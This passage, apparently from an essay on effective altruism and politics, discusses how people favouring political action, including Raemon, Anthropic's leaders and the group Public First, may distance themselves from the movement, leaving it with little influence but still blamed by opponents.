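People who favor political action may also separate themselves from effective altruism. Raemon writes that he doesn't trust the EA community to build a political coalition well, and would rather appeal to people who share the rationalists' habits of argument. Anthropic's leaders already keep their distance from the movement, and Public First raises money from many people who have never belonged to it. Effective altruism could end up with little influence over the political campaign while the campaign's opponents continue to blame the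 movement for it.
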